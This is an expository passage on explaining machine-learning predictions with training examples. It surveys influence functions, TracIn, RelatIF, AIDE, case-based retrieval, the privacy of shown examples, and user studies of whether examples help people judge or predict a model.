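Influence functions assume that training has reached a point where the average loss cannot get any smaller nearby. Training of large networks usually stops well before that. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the assumption by following what happened during training. Their method, TracIn, relies on the fact that a network learns in small steps, each of which moves the parameters against the gradient of the examples used in it. If a step uses only example *z* and has size *η*, it lowers the loss on the new object by about *η* (*g*ₓ · *g*_z). The weight of *z* is the sum over all the steps that used it:

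*η*₁ (*g*ₓ · *g*_z at step 1) + *η*₂ (*g*ₓ · *g*_z at step 2) + …

If the weights were computed from the exact changes in loss instead of this approximation, the weights of all the training examples would add up to the total fall in the new object's loss over training. The weight therefore measures how much *z* contributed during training, which can differ from the effect of leaving *z* out. Garima and colleagues give the example of a training set with two copies of the same image. Removing one copy may change nothing because the network still learns from the other. Each copy then has an influence near zero when measured by removal, even if the pair matters a great deal, whereas gradient tracing assigns weight to both.

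Real training uses batches of examples at each step, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls a version of the calculation that uses one example per step unrealistic. Storing every step is also impractical, so Garima and colleagues use a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints. On handwritten digits, the approximation for single steps correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss. Using checkpoints loses more accuracy, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists them as a possible source of error. The choice of checkpoint matters because the gradients become tiny late in training. A checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the step-by-step weights better than the final one.

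Garima and colleagues also applied the method to California house prices, to find what they call model-based comparables. For houses in expensive Palo Alto, the supporting examples came from elsewhere in the Bay Area and from Sacramento, San Francisco and Los Angeles. One was on Santa Catalina, an island off the southern coast. That example may well have helped the network learn about expensive places, but few estate agents would use it as a comparable sale.

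### How far to trust the estimates

Influence functions work well for simple models. Koh and Liang removed training digits one at a time, retrained a logistic regression each time, and found that the actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates. They also tested a small image network, but continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. That is an easier test, because a network trained from a new random start can reach different parameters even on identical data.

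The evidence for deep networks is much less reassuring. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews work that found discrepancies between influence-function estimates and actual retraining, and attributes them to the irregular shape of the loss, the random starting point and the details of the training procedure. The estimates may agree better with the effect of removing an example while holding the network close to its original predictions. That effect is reasonable to measure, but it is not what most people would understand by "without this example, the model would have predicted something else".

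The estimates can also fail to identify any supporting examples. Yeh and colleagues found that for over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, every training image had an influence of exactly zero. However, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, cite researchers who found in 2023 that influence functions were less fragile than earlier work suggested. Those researchers also objected to judging the estimates by retraining, because retraining is itself random.

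Comparisons between methods haven't settled which is best either. Garima and colleagues found that TracIn recovered more planted labelling errors than influence functions or representer points. Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a collection of text messages, such as labelling most French messages as spam. They then checked how many of the examples returned for a French message were also French. Across three such rules, 52% to 93% of the examples returned by influence functions were relevant, compared with 22% to 38% for TracIn. How well a method finds wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how well it explains a particular prediction.

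Newer approximations mostly aim to reduce computation. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, too many to invert directly. Zhu and Cangelosi describe EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, and SOURCE, which combines influence functions with tracing through the training process and is more accurate when training has not converged. For large models, researchers often compute gradients for only some of the parameters. A large estimated influence is a reason to examine an example, but it is weak evidence that the example changed the prediction.

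### Why the top of the list explains badly

Even if the estimates were perfect, the top of the list would still often hold the outliers and mislabelled cases that Schoenegger and Roth warn about. An example that the network fits badly has a large gradient, which gives it influence over many predictions at once. This is why sales B and C outweighed A in the house-price case.

Barshan and colleagues measured the problem on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, listing five supporting images for each. The lists contained only 4,869 different training images, though they could have covered most of the training set. The network gave these images an average probability of 51%. Garima and colleagues had the same problem with gradient tracing, and removed the examples that the network misclassified from the lists they displayed.

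Barshan and colleagues' correction, RelatIF, divides each example's influence on the prediction by a measure of its effect on the whole model. One version uses ‖*H*⁻¹*g*_z‖, the size of the change in the parameters, and another uses the square root of the example's influence on itself. Both rank an example highly if it mainly affects this prediction, even if the effect is small in absolute terms.

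With the correction, the five-image lists drew on more than 26,000 training images, and the average probability rose above 90%. The two methods also chose different examples to explain why a network that predicts the language of a surname labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. Ordinary influence chose Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai", while RelatIF chose "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other Russian names ending in "-kov".

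The examples RelatIF chooses also seem to keep most of their effect on the prediction. For each of 100 handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues retrained the model without the top training example from each method in turn. The loss on the digit changed by an average of 0.0106 for ordinary influence, about 0.0085 for RelatIF and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors were around 0.0025, so the difference between ordinary influence and RelatIF could easily be chance. Removing RelatIF's choice had a much smaller side effect on the model, moving its parameters only about a tenth as far as removing the ordinary choice.

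### Examples for and against

Nematov and colleagues object that RelatIF can throw away useful outliers. If a photograph contains both a dog and a fish, the most helpful training examples may be other odd photographs with both animals, because they show which label the annotators chose. Their method, AIDE, keeps an outlier if it resembles the new object. It also sorts the examples by whether they support or oppose the prediction, and by whether they have the predicted label:

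| | Predicted label | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support | Support by contrast |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

Within each group, AIDE first keeps only examples with unusually large influence. It then chooses a small set with a high total of *α* × influence + *β* × similarity, plus *γ* × the diversity of the set. Similarity means closeness in the embedding, and the diversity term keeps near-duplicates from filling the display. Nematov and colleagues used *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.5, so after the first filter, similarity is weighted four times as heavily as influence.

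In the test with planted rules, 88% to 99% of AIDE's supporting examples followed the relevant rule, against 22% to 59% for RelatIF. A minority of messages broke each rule, and AIDE also chose these as opposing examples far more often than RelatIF did. The test suits AIDE, though, because messages in French, or short messages with a question mark, probably lie close together in the embedding, where a method that favours similarity should find them.

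Opposing examples can help explain a network's mistake. In one case, a network labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. The supporting examples were dogs with people, the opposing examples were fish with people, and the fish shown for contrast had no people in them. Together, the groups suggested that the network had learned to associate people with dogs, a pattern that would have been harder to spot from the five supporting examples alone. Nematov and colleagues then found other misclassified fish photographs with people in them.

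AIDE chooses which groups to display according to what the user wants. If the user thinks a prediction is correct, it shows support and support by contrast. It shows support and oppose for an ambiguous prediction, and all four groups for a wrong one. This is awkward for someone who consults the examples to find out whether the prediction is right, because if they start by assuming that it is, they will see no opposing examples. Showing some opposing examples every time would be safer. In a survey of 33 volunteers, most rated the groups as helpful, but the volunteers didn't see a rival method or have to use the examples to make a decision.

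### Cases nearer the boundary

The idea that the closest case may not be the best explanation predates these methods. In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued that a case lying between the new one and the decision boundary, where the prediction would change, is more convincing than the nearest neighbour. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns 20,000. The nearest past applicant earned 19,500 and was also refused, but the new applicant can object that the extra 500 might have been enough. They can't make that objection if the bank instead cites a refused applicant who earned 24,000 and was otherwise alike.

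Doyle and colleagues therefore rank cases by a separate measure of usefulness for explanation. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, found ways to retrieve such cases with less hand-built knowledge. The loan example needs some knowledge because its argument works only if everyone agrees that a higher income makes repayment more likely. Images have no obvious equivalent, since a handwritten 7 nearer the boundary with 1 may just look like a badly written 7.

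If the model was wrong to refuse the loan, a convincing example of a past refusal makes the wrong decision harder to challenge. To help customers judge the decision for themselves, a bank could also show them the most similar past applicant who received a loan. Keane and colleagues call such a case the nearest unlike neighbour.

### Scoring the selection as a whole

All these methods mostly judge examples one at a time, but a user sees them as a set. Five near-copies of one document may each deserve a high rank, yet four of them add little. Schoenegger and Roth therefore score the whole set, by how well it can rebuild the gradient of the prediction it is supposed to explain. Their *selection relevance score* works as follows:

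1. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss on the output to be explained.
2. Compute the gradients of the *k* selected training examples.
3. Find weights for the examples, none negative and all adding up to one, so that the weighted sum of their gradients comes close to *g*.
4. Divide the squared length of *g* by the squared length of the remaining error, averaging each over many outputs, and express the ratio in decibels (ten times its base-10 logarithm).

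A set that scores 0 dB approximates *g* no better than a list of zeros would. Suppose *g* is (4, 0) and two selected examples have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). Equal weights give (3, 0), which is off by 1 in the first position. The ratio of *g*'s squared length to the squared error is 16/1, or about 12 dB. Now suppose the selected examples are two outliers with the gradients (30, 40) and (30, −40). The closest weighted average to *g* is (30, 0), which has a squared error of 676 and scores about −16 dB.

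Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, on a large collection of instructions and answers. They then looked for supporting examples for 1,000 test texts among 86,600 training texts. Two recent methods, DataInf and LESS, estimated influence from gradients. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, ranked the training texts by the words they share with the test text. These are the scores for ten selected texts:

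| How the ten texts were chosen | DataInf and LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ranked (most influential, or most words in common) | about −22 to −23 dB | 22.2 dB |
| At random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Lowest ranked | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

For both gradient methods, the ten most influential texts scored far below ten random ones. The ten most helpful texts, those whose removal should raise the loss most, also scored far below random. Choosing a more varied set from the 100 most influential texts raised the score by a few decibels, but it stayed well below random. For BM25, the best mix of rank and variety reached 30 dB, which leaves an error of a thousandth. A score that high would be easiest to reach if the training data contained near-copies of the test texts.

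The least influential texts score well, but this doesn't mean a user should see them. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that they score well because removing them would hardly disturb the prediction. A simpler explanation is that the weights must add up to one, so large gradients cannot shrink to fit. The outliers in the example above therefore score badly even though they point in useful directions. Texts with almost no gradient rebuild almost nothing, so they score close to 0 dB whatever they are about, which probably explains a score of −0.1 dB.

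Schoenegger and Roth also checked the score against a second measure. They trained each model for one more step on the selected texts and recorded whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random texts did. The correlation with the relevance score was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among those above 0 dB. The score therefore seems useful for recognising a good set but of little use for telling which of two bad sets is worse, and all the average scores for the gradient methods fall in the bad range. The strongest practical result is how well plain word overlap did. No one has yet tested whether people learn more from a set that scores 30 dB than from one that scores −20 dB.

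### Examples that cannot be shown

An example can be ideal by every measure above even though the user has no right to see it. A hospital can't show one patient another patient's scan and diagnosis just because a network rated their scans as similar. Removing the name may not be enough, since a rare disease or an unusual salary can identify a person. In Koster and Krüger's salary forecast, three of the five supporting records came from one man, so anyone who recognised him would learn what he earned in earlier years. One of the opposing examples that Nematov and colleagues print for their spam filter is a message accusing somebody of stealing the sender's phone number from an employer's files. That message comes from a public dataset, but a filter trained on a company's own messages could show users private ones.

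The risk of exposing training data grows with the number of predictions explained. In Barshan and colleagues' experiment, RelatIF listed five images for each of 10,000 predictions, and together these lists revealed more than half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary influence revealed fewer than a tenth of them, but it favours outliers, which are often the easiest to identify when the training examples are people.

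A company could show only examples from people who have agreed to it. The examples with the most weight may then be missing, which makes the explanation less faithful, and the user should know that the list is incomplete. The company could also choose from a separate collection of public or specially licensed examples. Embedding distance works for any example, whether or not the network trained on it. Garima and colleagues note that gradient tracing does too, and the weight then estimates how much an example would have helped if the training had included it. These substitutes can show a user what the network treats as similar, but they played no part in producing the prediction. Generated images or records would have the same problem, and their labels would not be observations of anything real.

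## What people can and cannot infer from the examples

Once the supporting examples are on the screen, the user still has to work out what they mean for the new object. This takes four steps:

1. Compare the new object with each example and note what they share.
2. Check whether the examples have the same label.
3. Give more attention to the examples with larger weights.
4. Decide whether the resemblance has anything to do with the label.

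The first three steps need only care, but the fourth needs some knowledge of the task. Boström (2024), in *Examples*, a set of worked cases for the xrf software package, includes a game of noughts and crosses that makes the difference clear. A forest predicts from the final board whether crosses have won. These are the five training boards with the most weight for one new board:

| Board | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Have crosses won? | Example weight |
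|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | X O X | – X X | O O O | | |
| 1 | – – X | – X X | O O O | No | 0.32 |
| 2 | – O X | – X X | O O X | Yes | 0.21 |
| 3 | X – X | – – X | O O O | No | 0.19 |
| 4 | X X – | – X – | O O O | No | 0.16 |
| 5 | X O O | – X X | O – X | Yes | 0.12 |

The labels disagree, with 67% of the weight on "no". Counting matching squares doesn't help much, because boards 1, 2 and 3 each differ from the new board in two squares and don't all have the same label. But anyone who knows the rules can see that boards 1, 3 and 4 have the same winning row of noughts as the new board, while boards 2 and 5 have a line of crosses that it lacks. Boards 2 and 5 are therefore irrelevant, and crosses have lost. Of course, someone who knows the rules could have said so without any examples, and someone who doesn't know them is left with the 67%. (The full forest, using all the training boards,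 gave crosses a 63% probability of having won.)

### The misread 7

The user faces much the same situation with the handwritten 7 that Boström's forest classified as a 2. The forest gave the 2 a probability of 0.75, based on five training images whose labels also disagree. Two other classes have some weight, so at most three of the five images can be 2s.

It is less clear which classes those are. Boström prints the probabilities as 0, 0, 0.75, 0.09, 0, 0, 0.16, 0, 0, which is nine entries for ten digits. If the missing zero belongs at the end, the 0.09 is for 3 and the 0.16 is for 6. If it belongs just before the 0.16, the 0.16 is for 7, the correct answer. The difference would matter to a user, who would have a 7 on the screen to compare with the new digit only in the second case.

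A forest's probabilities are just the weighted labels, so steps 2 and 3 only give the user the 0.75 again, which the software could have printed by itself. The user can learn more only by looking at the images. For example, the 2s might have short, flat bases that make them look like 7s, and the mistake would then seem understandable.

The user could better judge whether the prediction is reliable by knowing how often the forest is wrong when a quarter of the weight lies with other classes, but the five images don't show this. A user who can read digits will reject the prediction at a glance anyway.

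Examples are more useful when the user knows something relevant but doesn't already know the answer. In another of Boström's worked cases, a house in Miami is valued from five sales, with prices of 168,000, 115,000, 115,000, 120,000 and 81,500 dollars. The weighted sum is 128,643 dollars. The cheapest of the five houses has almost the same floor area as the one being valued, a slightly larger plot and the same quality rating, and it is closer to the city centre. An estate agent might suspect that its owner had to sell in a hurry. Dropping that sale and rescaling the other weights raises the valuation to about 136,000 dollars. The house being valued actually sold for 133,000. The agent's suspicion could be wrong, but the model can't take a hurried sale into account, because none of its 15 features records why an owner sold.

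### Why the model's reason stays open

Examples can show which training objects the model treats as similar to the new one, but not which shared properties make them similar. Dong and colleagues illustrate EBE-DNN with a photograph of a blue car and its ten nearest neighbours at layer 14. Most of the neighbours have a similar front, and six are blue. They conclude that colour contributes to the classification but matters less than structure.

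The ten photographs fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a network that relied mostly on colour, or only on shape. Suppose a training set contains only blue hatchbacks and red lorries, and one network uses only colour while another uses only shape. Both would classify a new blue hatchback as a car and rank the blue hatchbacks in the training set as most similar to it, so their explanations could be the same. The networks would classify a red hatchback differently, but a user could not tell this from the explanation for the blue one.

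"Six out of ten" is also hard to interpret without knowing how common blue cars are in the training data. Six is a lot if one car in ten is blue, but about what chance would produce if half are. Dong and colleagues also take the fact that tyres are visible in all ten neighbours as a sign that tyres are critical. But nearly every photograph of a car shows its tyres, so ten cars picked at random would probably show them too.

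Even a real excess of blue cars would show only that the embedding at layer 14 records colour. That is enough for colour to affect the neighbour vote, but the original network's later layers might not use it. Depending on which layer the developer chose, a user could also decide that the reason was colour, shape or simply being a vehicle. In the earliest layers, the neighbours share the photograph's blue-and-white colour scheme but not much of its structure. In the middle layers, bonnets and headlights match better, and by layers 19 and 20 some of the neighbours look quite unlike the original car.

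The obvious way to find out is to repaint the car and run the network again. *Explicating feature contribution using Random Forest proximity distances* (2018) describes a similar test for forests that classify handwritten digits. The test flips the pixels of a misclassified digit between black and white, one at a time, and measures whether each flip moves the digit nearer to the training digits of the correct class or those of the wrong one. We can learn things about the model's reasons from this test that we can't learn from the neighbours alone.

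*On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* (2024) uses abductive explanations, which are sets of conditions on the features that guarantee the prediction. It also requires each explanation to cover enough reference examples supplied by the user. Such an explanation does identify a sufficient reason for the prediction, but it is stated in terms of the features, so a chemist would again have to interpret positions in a molecular fingerprint.

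### Two examples and a person thinking aloud

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recorded what people do with examples by asking 26 participants to think aloud while using a model. (This is not the Chen whose theorem about *f*, *g* and *z* came up earlier.) Half of the participants judged whether someone in the 2018 US census data earned more than $50,000, from details such as age, occupation and hours worked. The other half read online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Random forests made the predictions. The participants were far from typical users, since 73% had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

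Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then again with the model's predictions. Eight predictions came with feature-based explanations and eight came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data. For each neighbour, participants saw both the true label and the model's prediction, so they could tell whether the model had been right about it. The model was right about 10 of the 16 cases. Copying the nearest neighbour's label would have been right 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for biographies.

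| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with feature-based explanations | Person with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People with examples did better than people alone, the model alone or someone copying the neighbour's label. Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory, and the improvement over people working alone was borderline (p = 0.07 for incomes and 0.04 for biographies). People may also have improved partly because they saw each case a second time, although that wouldn't explain why examples helped more than feature-based explanations.

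The complementary performance is more doubtful, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra cases that the model got wrong. On ordinary test data, the models were right 80.8% of the time for incomes and 75.4% for biographies. If participants had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, but had seen them in those proportions, their accuracy would have been about 80.7% and 75.8%, practically the same as the models'.

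#### Three ways of overriding the model

Some participants overrode the model because they already had a strong view of the answer. One ignored the prediction for a truck driver, reasoning that hauling private goods pays well. When participants had only a weak view, they tended to study the explanation more closely and defer to the model if they found nothing wrong with it.

Others used what they knew about the features to judge whether an example was really comparable, or to work out what a difference between the two cases implied. One participant thought that having an associate's degree instead of a bachelor's could matter at the person's age. Another correctly rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did those of the two neighbours, who were both professors. Examples could also teach people about the task. One participant was leaning towards "psychologist"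 but switched to "teacher" after noticing an organisation that also appeared in a neighbour's biography and realising that it had to do with teaching.

The third way was to notice signs that the model was unreliable, above all that it had been wrong about the neighbours too. Chen and colleagues' counts suggest that this mattered most. Participants made 78 decisions in which they saw examples and the model was wrong. Adding up the two tasks gives these totals:

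| The model's predictions for the two neighbours | Decisions | Right when working alone | Right with the prediction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

Overall, examples hardly changed people's accuracy on the model's mistakes, but this average combines two opposite effects. People improved on their first answers when the model had been wrong about both neighbours, and otherwise did worse than they had alone. With feature-based explanations, the number of right answers on the model's mistakes fell from 31 to 16 out of 78. The groups in the table differ in how hard the cases were, so the counts don't prove that the neighbours made the difference. But most participants who started with the right answer were eager to discredit the model once they noticed that it had been wrong about both neighbours.

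This was an excellent warning sign, because it never appeared in the 130 decisions where the model was right. But it describes the model's record on similar cases, which a system could state in one sentence without showing any examples. It can also appear only if the model makes mistakes on its own training data. The digit forest in *Explicating feature contribution using Random Forest proximity distances* classified all its training images correctly, so this warning could never appear among its neighbours, even though the forest misclassified 295 of 10,000 test digits.

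The warning may be more valuable to people who know little about the task, since it is the only one of the three ways that doesn't require such knowledge. The five participants who scored lowest without examples improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with them. However, people selected for a low first score usually do somewhat better the second time anyway.

Participants were poor at judging which explanations helped them. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature-based explanations had done better with examples.

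### When people and models see different likenesses

In the income task, participants could see what the neighbours had in common because ages and occupations were on the screen. With images, people have to rely on their own sense of what looks alike, which may not match the network's measure of similarity. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that is good at telling butterflies from moths, but whose nearest neighbour for an image can look quite different to a person. Training rewards the network for separating butterflies from moths, but not for placing butterflies close together when they look alike to a person.

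An odd-looking example is hard to interpret. The user may decide that the prediction is unreliable, even though the network has matched the images on a wing pattern that the user overlooked. Or the user may assume that such a pattern exists and accept a wrong prediction.

A developer could choose the examples with a second network trained to imitate human judgments of similarity. Liu and colleagues object that this would be persuasion rather than justification, since the second network had nothing to do with the prediction. They train a single network to do both jobs. People see a reference image and two others, and say which of the two is more like the reference. Training then minimises

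*λ* × (classification loss) + (1 − *λ*) × (similarity loss)

Each human judgment adds max(*d*₁ − *d*₂ + 1, 0) to the similarity loss, where *d*₁ is the distance in the embedding from the reference to the image people chose, and *d*₂ is the distance from the reference to the image they rejected. If *d*₁ is 2 and *d*₂ is 2.5, the judgment adds 0.5. It adds nothing if the rejected image is at least 1 farther away than the chosen one. Liu and colleagues set *λ* to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight.

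Liu and colleagues then tested whether the examples helped people classify images themselves, without seeing the model's prediction. Laypeople looking for pneumonia in chest X-rays reached 79.1% accuracy, which they report as 15.3% higher than with examples from an ordinary network. For butterflies and moths, accuracy improved by 34.8% over the ordinary network's examples but only 17.8% over a random baseline. The ordinary network's nearest neighbours were therefore worse than the random baseline, presumably because the image that people found more similar often belonged to the wrong class.

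Matching human similarity judgments helps only if people compare the relevant features. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with drawings of imaginary insects, whose class depends on the size of the head and body but not on the tail or texture. A program standing in for the user was given the nearest insect from each class and chose the class of the more similar one. When it weighted all four features equally, it was right 100% of the time with the new network's examples and 93% with the ordinary network's. When it compared only tail and texture, it was right 76% and 75% of the time.

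Liu and colleagues then changed the examples they gave the program to the nearest insect from the predicted class and the *furthest* insect from the other class. With the new network's examples, the program got every answer right, though it still compared only tails and textures and ignored heads and bodies. The choice of examples had steered it to the network's prediction, which was always correct in this simulation, and would presumably have steered it to a wrong prediction just as well. Better decisions with examples are therefore not proof of better understanding. Liu and colleagues used this arrangement only to evaluate the embeddings, and warn that it would probably cause overreliance in practice.

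### Marking the parts that matter

Several of Chen and colleagues' participants wanted the relevant parts of the examples marked. One suggested "highlighting the different and similar features". Such marks could narrow down the possible reasons for a prediction, but only if they depend on the model.

The highlighting in Boström's molecule displays shows how a training molecule differs from the new one, but not whether the difference affected the forest's prediction. According to the code Boström provides, the software finds the largest structure the two molecules share and colours the remaining atoms of the training molecule, without using the forest. Atoms found only in the new molecule remain unmarked. In one worked case, ten training molecules with values from 1.09 to 3.77 produce a prediction of 2.58, while the measured value is 1.42. A chemist might be able to explain the error from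 the drawings, but the colours don't indicate which of the differences matters.

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, use the network itself to link part of a new image to part of a training image. One of their two methods works like this:

1. Divide the new image into a grid of regions, each with its own embedding, and find the region that contributes most to the predicted class.
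2. Find the 50 nearest training images.
3. Among the regions that matter for classifying those images, find the one whose embedding is closest to the region from step 1.
4. Draw a box around both regions.

The other method uses irregular patches of similar pixels instead of a grid, so it works with more types of network. When a network labelled a zebra as a fence, this method linked the blue background and grass to training images of fences. Matching these patches suggests a much more specific mistake than showing a whole photograph of a fence would.

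Kenny and colleagues tested whether the patches mattered by covering them in the training images and continuing training. For photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random areas instead. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%. The patches mattered much more for birds than for everyday scenes, where a network can often use other objects in the picture.

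Kenny and colleagues also tested the boxes on 163 people. Participants saw 24 misclassified ImageNet photographs, each with one training image as an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct. The photographs formed two equal sets, and each participant saw boxes for only one. The average rating with boxes was 1.93 for one set and 1.77 for the other. Kenny and colleagues take this difference as evidence that boxes affect people's judgments of some images, but the two averages come from different photographs, and they note that the first set got higher ratings in general.

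Comparing the same photographs with and without boxes is more informative. In the first set, four photographs were ambiguous enough for people to give the wrong label some credit. Their ratings averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without (p = 0.036 one-tailed, about 0.07 two-tailed). Kenny and colleagues chose this group only after seeing the ratings, so the evidence is weak.

The boxes also made wrong labels seem more correct. In one case, the network had labelled a photograph of a pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The box highlighted the lemon, and Kenny and colleagues reasonably argue that people were right to become more lenient. But someone looking for wrong labels would have done slightly worse with the boxes than without them.

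*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) highlights the pixels in a training image that most affect its estimated influence on a prediction. The method scores the training image by how closely its gradient aligns with the new image's gradient, then calculates how much that score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly. The same training image can therefore have different pixels highlighted for different predictions. In a photograph of a person with a dog, the method highlighted the person when explaining the prediction for a new picture of a person, and the dog when the new picture showed a dog.

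Highlighting the influential part of a training image addresses the problem with the blue cars fairly directly. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network learned to use the square as a shortcut and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, the most influential training image showed a sheep and a red square, and either could have been the reason for its influence. The method highlighted the square. Grad-CAM, a common feature-based method, highlighted the sheep in the new image because that image had no red square.

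Bacha and George knew the right answer in that case because they had planted the square. They also ran a more general check on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. In each training image, they kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, replaced the rest with the dataset's average value and trained the network for one more step on the result. The loss on the new image fell by an average of 0.156, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The highlighted pixels therefore seem to carry more of the influence. These experiments involved no users, so they don't show whether someone who had not planted the red square would work out from the highlighted pixels what had gone wrong.

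## Whether examples help people predict what the model will do

Supporting examples often don't establish why the model made a prediction, but a person might still learn from them how the model tends to behave. Researchers test this with forward prediction, in which people predict the model's output for a new input. In the counterfactual version, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. For example, a client might see that the model valued a house at 410,000 based on three sales, then predict its valuation of the same house with a fourth bedroom.

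A person can score high on either test without understanding the model. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is right 90% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the classifier can predict its output 90% of the time by reading each review and giving the true label. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test reviews so that the classifier classifies only half of them correctly. Giving the true label then scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

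An explanation can also reveal the prediction it explains. Anyone who sees three sales with their example weights can work out the valuation by multiplying and adding. In a forward test, researchers therefore have to explain some of the model's predictions and ask people to predict others.

Some researchers now replace the human participants with language models, which are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how these models can bypass the explanations. A language model that can solve the task itself has little need for them. Recent tests on language models also mostly leave out training examples. For instance, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares feature-based explanations put into words with the reasons that language models write for their own answers, and neither kind shows training examples.

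### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine these controls. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their accuracies were 81% and 83%. The forward test had four steps:

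1. Participants study 16 inputs with their true labels and the network's predictions.
2. Without looking back, they predict the network's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the original 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the network's prediction and a changed version of the input. They predicted the network's output for the changed version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Half of the changes altered the network's output.

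One of the five kinds of explanation came from a prototype network. This network learns a fixed set of typical cases, or prototypes, for each class (40 for reviews and 20 for incomes), and gives a new input the class of the prototype nearest to it in the embedding. Participants saw that prototype, a score for the predicted class, and up to six words or features that contributed most to the match. LIME, a common feature-based method, gives a weight to each of five features. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction, and the decision boundary method shows a series of small changes that would reverse it. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

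| Explanation | Forward prediction | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four together | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Before seeing explanations, participants averaged about 70% on the forward test and 63% on the counterfactual test. Only the prototype's counterfactual gain was statistically significant (p = 0.032), and the evidence for it is weaker than that p-value suggests. With ten independent comparisons, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if no explanation had any effect. Counterfactual accuracy also rose with each of the other four kinds of explanation, by 5.2 points on average. No group answered the questions twice without explanations, so part of the rise may come from having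 a second try.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to make predictions. If so, most uses of supporting examples would avoid this problem, because the examples normally appear beside the prediction they explain. The forward test is also demanding, because participants had already seen 16 labelled inputs with the network's predictions. It therefore measures what explanations add to plain examples of the network's behaviour.

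Two test sentences suggest when a prototype helps. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the changed version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny". The prototype was another lukewarm review, and the display marked "but" and "funny" as important to the match. With either this explanation or LIME's, participants correctly predicted that the output would stay positive in five of six responses, up from three of six. For a review of a "bittersweet film", the prototype was praise for a different film, with no words marked. It gave participants little indication that replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and "human" with "devoid", among other changes, would make the output negative. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses were right.

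Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better counterfactual predictions, so asking people whether an example was helpful is a poor substitute for testing how well they predict the model's output.

### Choosing examples to change a person's guess

The prototype network picks the example nearest to the input, whatever the person looking at it already believes. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, choose examples by their expected effect on that person. Their method, Bayesian teaching, uses a second model to simulate a learner who sees only the examples. The probability of choosing a set of examples is proportional to

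*f*(the classifier's label | the new image, the examples)

where *f* is the probability that the simulated learner gives the new image the same label as the classifier.

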